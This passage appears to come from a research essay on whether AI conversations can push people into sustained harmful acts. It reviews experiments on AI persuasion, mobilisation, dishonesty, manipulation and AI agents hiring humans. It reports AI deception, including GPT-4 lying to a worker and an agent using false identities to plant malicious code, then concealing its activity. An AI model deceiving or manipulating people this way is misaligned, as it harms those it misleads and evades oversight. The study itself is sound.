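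Not everyone who turns to violence starts out inclined to it. McCauley and Moskalenko describe several ways people join in political violence without first holding radical ideas. Some follow a friend or partner who is already involved, some want status or excitement, and some begin with minor acts and go a little further each time. Many of these routes depend on company that a chatbot can't provide. But they also find that people become more open to new ideas and new acquaintances when they lose social connections, as can happen when they lose a job. The clerk had just lost his job, but a great many people who lose their jobs never harm anyone.

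## Can one conversation get people to act?

To measure how a conversation changes what people do, researchers must give one group a persuasive conversation and a comparable group a different one, then count what each group does. Most experiments on AI persuasion have instead asked people for their opinions. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. A conversation's attitude effect is the change it causes in what people say they think, and its behaviour effect is the change it causes in what they do. The clerk's managers have reason to worry mainly about the behaviour effect.

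Several of the same researchers later measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Some people took part in both experiments.

### The petition experiments

Each participant got one of eight petitions that real campaign groups were running, on subjects like nuclear war, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. They said how much they supported it, then had a text conversation with a current model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this purpose. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

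About a fifth of the participants were in a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. The comparison therefore rules out the possibility that simply talking to an AI makes people more willing to sign things. It doesn't separate the model's persuasion from the effect of spending seven minutes thinking about the cause, because the control group spent that time on something else.

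Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign group and press the button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also measured other acts.

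| Act | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directing charity money to the campaign group rather than elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Giving away part of one's own bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus | – |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | – |

The donations were small, since the bonuses ranged from 50p to £4, and the average gift rose by only 8p. The effect on clicking is the weakest of these results, and it stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

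The table is poor evidence that the effect shrinks as the act demands more of people. Directing the charity money cost participants nothing, yet in the second experiment it still changed much less than signing did. A simpler explanation is that signing changed more because the models were instructed to get signatures. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for donations instead and raised giving by about 21% of a £1 bonus, more than professional canvassers did.

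The second experiment also compared eight persuasion strategies, and all of them worked. A combined strategy that could draw on all the others had the largest effect, at +23.7 pp, followed by implementation intentions at +21.2 pp and commitment escalation at +20.6 pp. Giving information about the issue had the smallest effect, at +16.2 pp. Emotional activation, identity labelling, anticipated regret and information about impact fell in between.

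This spread is narrow given how different the strategies were. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to this sort of persuasion may be getting people into the conversation, rather than finding the right technique. If so, a hostile persona wouldn't need to be especially skilful at manipulation to have some effect on easy acts. The narrow spread would also make sense if much of the effect came from attention to the cause and a direct request, which all eight strategies shared.

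Implementation intentions, the if-then plans that Sheeran and Webb found so useful, did only slightly better than average here. We can infer little from this about the clerk's calendar, because participants could sign as soon as the chat ended and didn't need a plan for acting days or weeks later.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed people's opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, they calculated the attitude effect and the behaviour effect for each of 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies of the second experiment, it was 0.18, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

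These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 and eight data points. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8, which don't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The correlations also compare kinds of conversation rather than individuals, so a participant whose mind changed could still have been more likely to sign than one whose mind didn't.

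The individual effects are more convincing than the correlations. The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. A conversation could evidently get people to sign without making them agree much more.

Information mattered more for changing opinions than for getting people to sign. In the first experiment, prompts telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of random persuasion prompts, but the two kinds of prompt had nearly the same effect on signing. Where participants said they had learned more, opinions had moved more (the correlations were 0.87 and 0.85), but signing hadn't (−0.15 and −0.16).

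An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore be a poor guide to which models or techniques get people to act. A model that is very good at winning arguments isn't necessarily good at producing accomplices. But a test showing that a model hardly changes anyone's opinion of revenge wouldn't be very reassuring, because the clerk didn't need to change his opinion of the managers to start writing letters.

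### People who already agreed

The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and changed behaviour mostly among people who already had. The first effect is persuasion in the narrow sense. Political scientists call the second mobilisation, which means getting existing supporters to act.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the scale explained this difference, since supporters who start near the top of a seven-point scale can't move up much and would show small attitude effects whatever the conversation did. They concluded that it didn't, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, so this result is less secure than the overall effect on signing.

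If this finding holds up, the people most at risk of acting after a hostile conversation are probably those who already wanted to harm someone, but the conversation could still make them much more likely to do it. The petition's supporters agreed with it beforehand, but many of them wouldn't have signed it without the chat.

But the clerk is only partly like these supporters. Someone who wants an end to nuclear weapons will usually have no objection to signing a petition about it. The clerk wanted the managers to suffer, but he may have had strong objections to forging letters to patients' families. The persona had to get him to act on his anger and also overcome his objections to the method. The petition experiments only show that a model can do something like the first.

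### What the effect means for 1,000 people

If 1,000 people had the persuasive conversation from the second experiment and 1,000 similar people had the neutral one, the first group would produce 197 more signatures on average, or about one extra for every five conversations. Some people in the first group would have signed anyway, and nobody could tell which signatures were extra. The weakest of the eight strategies would produce 162 extra signatures, and the strongest 237.

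The 19.7 pp increase in petition signing can't be used to estimate how many revenge campaigns conversations would cause. If 1 in 100,000 people with a grievance like the clerk's would do what he did without any conversation, adding 19.7 pp would give 197 campaigns per 1,000 conversations, which is absurd. Another method is to carry over the ratio. If the conversations had doubled signing, say from 20% to 40%, then doubling the rate of revenge campaigns would add one per 100,000 conversations, or 0.01 per 1,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, and nothing in the petition experiments supports either.

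How many people a conversation gets to act depends on how many were already close to acting. Many people are nearly willing to sign a petition about trees, so a little persuasion gets a lot of them to sign. Far fewer are nearly willing to commit a crime that takes five months, so the same amount of persuasion might get almost no one to do it. A crime also has obstacles that a petition doesn't, such as fear of prison and sympathy for the victims, and there's no particular reason to think a conversation reduces these as much as it reduces laziness.

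The conditions of the experiments also favoured action. Participants were earning about £12 an hour and had agreed to talk to an AI, so they stayed and listened closely. It is harder to get people to do this outside a paid study. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to an unpaid conversation with a chatbot about their behaviour online, and only about 20% accepted one version of the invitation and 9% the other. Low uptake is a serious problem for anyone who wants to send persuasive chatbots to strangers, but it matters less for the clerk, who started the conversation himself and stayed for an hour.

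The petition experiments also took place in one sitting. The form appeared while the arguments were fresh, and participants finished acting within a minute or two. The clerk has to start the next day, after the chat is closed, and keep going.

### When the act costs more

Few experiments have tested whether talking to an AI leads people to do something expensive or inconvenient. In one of the better ones, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The vaccine protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer, and parents had to pay $48 to $183 a dose for it. The researchers randomly chose half of the 180 school classes and gave the parents in those classes access to a GPT-4-based chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine.

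After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. The groups didn't differ in how much their willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine had changed. Nearly three quarters of the chatbot group had been willing at the start. The chatbot again seems to have mobilised people who were already willing, this time in another country and for an act that costs money.

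Three outcomes of the trial can be ranked roughly by how much effort they took. For every 1,000 parents with the chatbot, about 315 more consulted a health professional about the vaccine than in the control group, 53 more booked a vaccination or went ahead with it, and 12 more had their daughter vaccinated. The increase shrank steeply as the act became more demanding, but the ratio between the groups grew, from about 2.8 for consulting to 3.9 for booking or vaccinating. For vaccination alone the ratio was about 18, but this is based on only 17 vaccinated girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group. A conversation could thus have a small absolute effect on a demanding act and still multiply the number of people who do it.

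The ladder is limited evidence for several reasons. Waits for the most popular version of the vaccine ran to half a year or more, so the shortage partly explains the low number of vaccinations. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents to report consultations and bookings. Most parents logged in only once or twice, but the researchers sent all of them the link again every four days, and these reminders may have prompted some of them to act. Schools and doctors also approve of vaccinating children, so the parents had support at each step that the clerk would lack.

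The largest figure for people acting on what an AI told them comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which used a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about subjects like health, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. That again suggests that people hold back somewhat when more is at stake, though most still reported following the advice.

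But people who report following advice may not have acted because of it. Someone who was already planning to leave a job, and hears from an AI that this sounds sensible, can truthfully report having followed the advice. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the 19.7 percentage points from the petition experiments, which were measured against a control group. People may also report following advice that they only partly followed.

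### When talking changed nothing

Two other experiments found no effect on behaviour, but they differed too much from the petition experiments to count as failed replications.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. But they promised an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

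With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers found only weak evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice, but the results make a large increase in giving unlikely.

The model, however, had no instructions to increase giving. Its role was to advise, and it mostly supported what the person already had in mind. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the person it was talking to.

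This fits the distinction between hostility and flattery. A model that follows the user's lead may be very well liked without changing what the user thinks or does. The petition models pursued a goal of their own, which is closer to what a hostile persona does. If the clerk's AI had only agreed with him, the lottery experiment would be the better comparison. He might have felt understood and left the managers alone.

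The Reddit experiment is stronger evidence against the worry about the clerk, because its chatbots were meant to help people behave better. Foote and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven large communities to reach people whose comments had been removed as toxic. Of the 893 who agreed to take part, some were put in a control group and the rest were offered a conversation with a chatbot. In the second round, about a third of conversations included some genuine reflection, and a few people said they would try to change. Over the following four weeks, the chatbot group's comments were not statistically significantly less toxic than the control group's.

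Like the clerk's campaign, this required people to keep behaving differently long after the chat had ended. Many of them seem to have meant what they said, but it made no measurable difference. However, the chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, and the typical conversation had only three messages from each side. The chatbots were also asking people to stop insulting others, which some of them enjoyed or thought their targets deserved. That is closer to persuading opponents than to mobilising supporters. An AI might have more easily persuaded the same users to post more insults.

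People don't accept just any argument from an AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. A persona whose argument for forging letters is obviously poor might therefore fail to persuade the clerk, however much he likes being agreed with.

### An experiment that would show the effect of cost

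Nobody could ethically test whether an AI can talk a person into a campaign like the clerk's. But researchers could measure how a conversation's effect falls as a lawful, harmless act becomes more demanding. For now, they have to infer this from studies of different acts in different countries.

Such an experiment would keep the cause the same and change only the act. All the participants might discuss a local campaign to protect woodland. The researchers would then randomly assign each person one request: to sign a petition, write a letter in their own words, give £20 of their own money, attend an evening meeting, or volunteer every Saturday for two months. Each person would get only one request because someone who has just signed a petition may feel they have done enough, or feel committed to doing more.

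The study would test each request on three groups. One would talk to an AI trying to persuade them, one would discuss woodland with an AI that had no such aim, and one would read a well-written leaflet containing the same request. Comparing the first group with the second would show how much of the effect comes from attention to the subject, and comparing it with the third would show how much a conversation adds to what a person could read anyway. Measuring support beforehand would show whether the effect still comes mainly from mobilising people who already agreed when the act is difficult. Some participants would be able to act at once and others only after a week, and the researchers would check attendance and payments rather than ask participants about them.

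To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of people who take a demanding action, a study would need roughly 2,300 participants in each group. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 in each. Participants would also have to consent in advance to the possibility that an AI will try to influence them, and be able to withdraw a signature or get their money back afterwards.

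The results would show whether the effect on a demanding act is a tenth or a thousandth of the effect on signing a petition, and whether the ratio between the groups holds steady as the numbers fall. They still wouldn't apply directly to the clerk. Volunteering for two months takes about as much persistence as some revenge campaigns, but it doesn't require people to do anything they believe is wrong.

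## Will people do wrong because an AI urges, pays or deceives them?

Even after an hour with the persona, the clerk's conscience could stop him from forging a letter to a grieving family. An AI could overcome that kind of reluctance by urging a person on so that the act seems more acceptable, paying them to do it anyway, or lying about its purpose so that they see nothing wrong with it.

### Urging

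*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI advice makes people more dishonest. In the study, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the number, which nobody could check. The possible payment rose from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Most first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other participants had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice, had written the rest. A control group read nothing.

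If everyone had told the truth, the reports would have averaged 3.5, with sixes making up about 17% of them. These are the results for the control group and for people who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from an AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
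| Dishonest, from an AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

People exaggerated their rolls somewhat without advice, and more than twice as much when the AI encouraged them to lie. A rough calculation from the number of sixes reported suggests that about 5% of people who rolled a lower number claimed a six without advice, and about 19% did after the AI's dishonest advice. Even with that advice, around four in five of them didn't claim a six, though some may have told a smaller lie.

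Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference. Their reports averaged 4.61 when they knew and 4.59 when they didn't. The clerk knew all along that he was talking to an AI, but this result suggests that knowing wouldn't have protected him.

The dishonest advice may have worked partly by giving people an excuse to lie. People who had read it rated lying as more justifiable (41 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 28 for people who had read honest advice) and thought it was more common. But they answered these questions after reporting their number, so some may have been excusing a lie they had already told.

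Honest advice had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it. If the same is true of more serious wrongs, the ordinary Assistant might do little to restrain the clerk the next morning, even if he told it about the letters.

Lying about a die is a very small wrong, though. The lie took a second and had no visible victim, and claiming a six instead of a one was worth only 25p on average, because the researchers paid one participant in ten. Leib and colleagues cite research linking lies in this task to fare-dodging and skipping work, so it does measure something about real dishonesty, but it doesn't show how many people would forge a letter. The experiment could also understate an AI's influence. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and participants read at most 100 words of advice and couldn't reply, whereas the clerk's persona had an hour and could answer each of his doubts.

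*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whole conversations with a much newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which had hidden instructions to push them toward one side. For some participants, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while for others it was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided cards instead, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to persuasive reading.

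After discussing a policy, people could donate part of a small bonus and agree to sign a petition. After discussing an investment, they could stake another bonus on their plan and ask to see a financial adviser. After discussing a supplement, they could spend some of their bonus on a trial of it and ask to see a health adviser. The AI did significantly better than the cards on only two of these six acts, agreeing to sign the petition and staking the bonus.

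With the manipulative instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies in the policy conversations contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the extra manipulation didn't detectably increase either act. Similarly, the choice of strategy made only a modest difference in the petition experiments.

People tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and their beliefs tended to change more where it disparaged other people. The clerk's persona disparaged the managers for most of an hour. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for how many they tested. A model may also appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

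Akbulut and colleagues studied harmful methods rather than harmful acts. They couldn't ethically cause real harm, so nobody in the study had to do anything wrong. The die experiment involved wrongdoing but no conversation. The clerk's case involves both, and the clerk knows his victims by name.

### Paying

A paid helper doesn't have to share the aims of whoever is paying. Someone who delivers an envelope for $25 needn't hate the hospital's managers or even know who they are. But somebody has to provide the money and keep directing the work, and a persona that lasts for one conversation can't do either by itself.

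Some of this could come from services that let AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) hire people. The best known is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. A program can post a job there, choose a worker and put the pay in escrow, where the platform holds it until the worker finishes. A persona with access to such a service and to somebody's money could leave a job advert and a payment in place after the conversation ends.

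So far, people offering to work on RentAHuman far outnumber the AI agents offering jobs there. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported early figures from the platform of more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 agents posting jobs. RentAHuman now claims over 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, but a profile only shows that someone signed up.

Little paid work seems to have come from the adverts in the early months. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings about two weeks after the launch. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no places filled. The paper gives two conflicting counts of the places filled across all listings, the higher of which is 2.4% of the 12,049 advertised. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the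 application or paid. A WIRED reporter also earned nothing in two days of trying, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected on 31 May. RentAHuman had 980 of them, and two rival services had one between them. More than half of the 981 were already marked "cancelled". Of the 779 that asked for an actual task, nearly half required the worker to do something in the physical world, and over a third asked for a photo as proof.

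It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were AIs. In February, about a third of the listings came through software channels rather than the website, but a person could have been directing the software. All of those listings described the poster as human, so workers couldn't tell either. In May, only 72 of the 779 task listings named an agent or bot as the employer. Both studies were based on adverts, so neither shows how many tasks people did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, says the early findings on abuse need repeating on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises.

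Some adverts were for dubious work, and people still applied. The typical listing in February drew 29 applications, but one offering $12 to $15 for creating email accounts in bulk drew 87, and one seeking help with one-time login codes drew 79. Some applicants may not have realised the work could be part of a fraud, and others might have backed out once they did. But evidently people don't need much money to consider this kind of job.

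A paid helper would have to keep working to cause sustained harm. About a fifth of the task listings in May did ask for work, availability or proof on more than one occasion, but somebody has to be there each time. When the WIRED reporter hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, the agent offering it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

In the clerk's case, the obvious person to pay a helper is the clerk himself. The persona could suggest that he hire someone to run errands for the campaign, with his own money and under his instructions. As a willing accomplice, he could then do more, but everything would still depend on him. The persona could also promise the clerk money that doesn't exist, which would probably work until the first payment was due.

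### Deceiving

Someone who believes a good enough lie doesn't think he is doing wrong. Suppose the persona had told the clerk that the two managers were covering up patients' deaths and that the licensing board needed to know. He could send the complaint with a clear conscience, and might even be proud of it. He wouldn't fear prison, and he could ask his wife to help. He might still forget or put it off, but many of the reasons people abandon a crime would be gone. Deception suits some harmful acts better than others, because it is harder to give an innocent reason for forging letters than for sending a complaint.

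Dividing a job into harmless-looking pieces can also hide its purpose. Seven of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found came from an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and report what they learned to a web address. The researchers don't show that any harm resulted, but they point out that a similar job could trick workers into extracting information for an attack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that platforms therefore need to check how innocent-looking steps combine. Dividing a job this way is much easier for an agent that can hire many workers than for a persona talking to one person.

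AIs have been deceiving people in tests for some time. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with help from experimenters, had claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker had to believe the lie only long enough to solve the puzzle.

A far more ambitious deception failed in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. The agent created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer, who could approve changes to the project, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged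 the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of the exercise, nearly all by Mythos 5, and no evidence that they caused real harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it had to go beyond the rules to finish the task, but it sometimes behaved this way without that mistake. AISI is unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

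The agent tried to make the maintainer an unwitting accomplice, since approving changes is an ordinary part of a maintainer's work. Compared with a persona in a closed chat, it could work over a longer period, invent more people to support its story and respond when someone became suspicious. It still failed, but the maintainer's job included checking code from strangers, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The clerk's job doesn't include that kind of checking, and he already wants to believe the worst of the managers.

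A lie that has to last for months also has many more chances to fail. If every letter, phone call and meeting had a 5% chance of exposing it, it would have only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. The real chances aren't independent, because someone who has explained away one contradiction may find the next easier to dismiss. But the board would ask the clerk for names and dates, and a former colleague might know that a supposedly dead patient is alive.

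A lie is harder to expose when it includes a reason why no evidence will be found. If the clerk believes that the managers have destroyed the evidence, he won't be surprised when the board finds none, and may take it as proof that they were thorough. A false belief can survive a lot of contrary evidence, as it has in people who acted violently on delusions, sometimes after long contact with a chatbot.

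### Which could keep someone going for months

Deception seems more likely than urging or payment to cause sustained harm after one conversation, as long as the story is hard to check and fits what the person already suspects. A person who believes they are exposing a crime has a reason to continue without further encouragement from the AI. But if they discover the deception, they may go straight to the police.

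Urging seems more likely to produce a single act than a campaign. It could push someone who already wants revenge into sending a first letter, but he might have to overcome his scruples again before the second, with only the memory of the persona's approval to encourage him. Having sent one letter might also make the next one easier, though. Of the three methods, pay is the least likely to work without someone to keep providing money and direction.

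This ranking relies more on reasoning than on measurements. To test urging properly, researchers would need to have an AI encourage a small dishonesty with a real victim, such as taking a little money from another participant, and give people the chance to repeat it over several weeks. They could study deception by telling people a harmless false story and recording how long they kept acting on it when they had ways to check. For pay, the most useful figures would be how many jobs people have finished for AI employers and how often they returned for another.

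## Does the influence last once the conversation is over?

If the clerk believes a good enough lie, he may not need more encouragement from the persona, but he has to keep believing it for five months. Few experiments can show whether people keep believing a lie that long. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that nearly all studies of AI persuasion measured opinions straight after the conversation. The longest follow-up appears to be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hackenburg and colleagues published the main results in June 2026 and contacted their participants again in September, five to ten months after most of the conversations.

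### AI against expert persuaders

The original experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

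The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Hackenburg and colleagues paid them to research the issues and offered a top prize of £1,000. The persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows the average rise in agreement compared with the control group.

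| Persuader | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | +4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | +6.9 pp |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | +7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | +8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | +9.7 pp |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | +13.9 pp |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did only as well as the coached debaters. The claims also didn't have to be true, since participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel lied to.

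In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more.

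### What remained in September 2026

In the follow-up, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI had originally raised agreement by 12.9 percentage points. By September, this effect had fallen to 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

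About 14% of the AI's effect on opinions had therefore survived, at least as large a share as survived of the human persuaders' effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect less, because the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people little chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner.

The people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The AI group gave 1.4 percentage points more than the canvasser group (interval −2.2 to 5.0), which was not a detectable difference. The original gap was 14.7 points, so at most about a third of it remained. However, the control group was small to begin with, so the follow-up could have missed a modest lasting effect.

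This second donation is the closest these experiments come to the clerk's campaign, because the clerk has to decide again before each letter. The AI was very good at getting people to give once, but it left them with no detectable inclination to give again. That is fairly good evidence that a single conversation can't set off a series of acts by persuasion alone. But the participants hadn't planned a second donation and probably weren't expecting the chance to make one, whereas the clerk has scheduled his letters on a calendar. The researchers also registered their plans in advance only for the original experiments, not for the follow-up.

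### Whether the influence fades at a steady rate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people one month after they had discussed a British political issue with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained.

If influence faded at a constant rate, people would lose the same share of what was left every month. If a share *r* were left after one month, *r*ᵗ would be left after *t* months. The middle of the one-month range is 39%, which would leave 0.39¹⁰, or almost nothing, after ten months. A constant rate that fits the ten-month result is far too slow to match the loss in the first month.

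| | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 36–42% | 14% |
| Constant rate that fits the first month | 39% | 0.01% |
| Constant rate that fits ten months | 82% | 14% |

No constant rate of loss fits both measurements. Even if the true effect in September was at the bottom of its confidence interval and everybody had answered after only five months, a constant rate would leave 50% of the effect after the first month, when only about 40% remained. People seem to have lost the effect quickly at first and then more slowly, with about 60% gone in the first month and then an average of about 11% of the remainder each month.

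This curve is rough because its two points come from different experiments with different models and issues. With only two points, we also can't tell whether the remaining influence keeps shrinking or is permanent.

Some changes fade quickly. In an experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after spending five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of that effect disappeared within a week, though a small part remained, mainly among the most extreme partisans.

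Other changes have persisted over short periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which analysed data from 400 people, those who had a reflective dialogue with an AI became more willing than a control group to accept that they might be wrong. The difference hadn't detectably faded after 14 days.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the shift in people's moral judgements grew from 8.7% on the researchers' index immediately after the conversation to 15.8% two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and their answers after a neutral conversation also rose by 5 points, which accounts for most of the apparent growth.

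The best-known case of influence that did not fade comes from an earlier study of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than a control group's on a 100-point scale. Ten days and two months later, it had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation.

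The journal *Science* has since warned readers about this paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the accompanying summary still reports an effect after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, though they may not have reproduced the two-month result.

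If the finding holds up, how long influence lasts probably depends on whether it changed a factual belief or a feeling. Someone who learns why a conspiracy theory is wrong may hear little afterwards to revive it, while the news presumably reinforces feelings about a rival party every day. The clerk might leave the conversation believing that the managers falsify records and disliking them more, and the belief could last longer than the dislike.

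But the people in that experiment moved toward the truth. Researchers who give people false beliefs correct those beliefs straight away, for ethical reasons, so these experiments can't show how long a false belief would have lasted without correction. The extra effect a conversation has over ordinary reading may also fade first. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI dialogue corrected misconceptions better than a textbook did at first, but its lead had shrunk two months later, though both groups were still better informed than a control group.

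### How the fading compares with the length of a campaign

If the clerk's opinions followed the rough curve from the political experiments, about 40% of the persona's effect would remain after one month and about a quarter after five months. His chance of sending the last letter might not fall at the same rate, because he might stop as soon as his willingness dropped below some level. That could happen in the second week or not at all.

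The persona's influence fades fastest soon after the conversation. Much more of it is therefore lost over a month than over an evening, but only a little more is lost over five months than over one. A false complaint to a licensing board could take an evening. In his essay on biological weapons, Amodei expected work on such a weapon to take weeks or months, even with constant help from an AI. For projects that long, the person would need another source of motivation for most of the work.

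The clerk would still have a motive after the influence faded, because he was already angry before the conversation. The persona may mainly have made him willing to forge letters, and he could lose that willingness while still hating the managers. He would be most willing if the calendar started with a letter the next morning, and would have time to lose most of that willingness if it started in three months.

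### What outlasts the opinion

The calendar he got from the conversation will be just as clear in the fifth month as on the first evening, even as his opinions fade, but he still has to want to open it. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI 15.0 points above the canvassers on helping them plan how to act, and 12.6 points above them on leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Even so, the lasting effect on giving was too small to detect. The ratings only measure how the conversations seemed to participants, and a person who remembers a discussion about planning has much less guidance than one with a written schedule.

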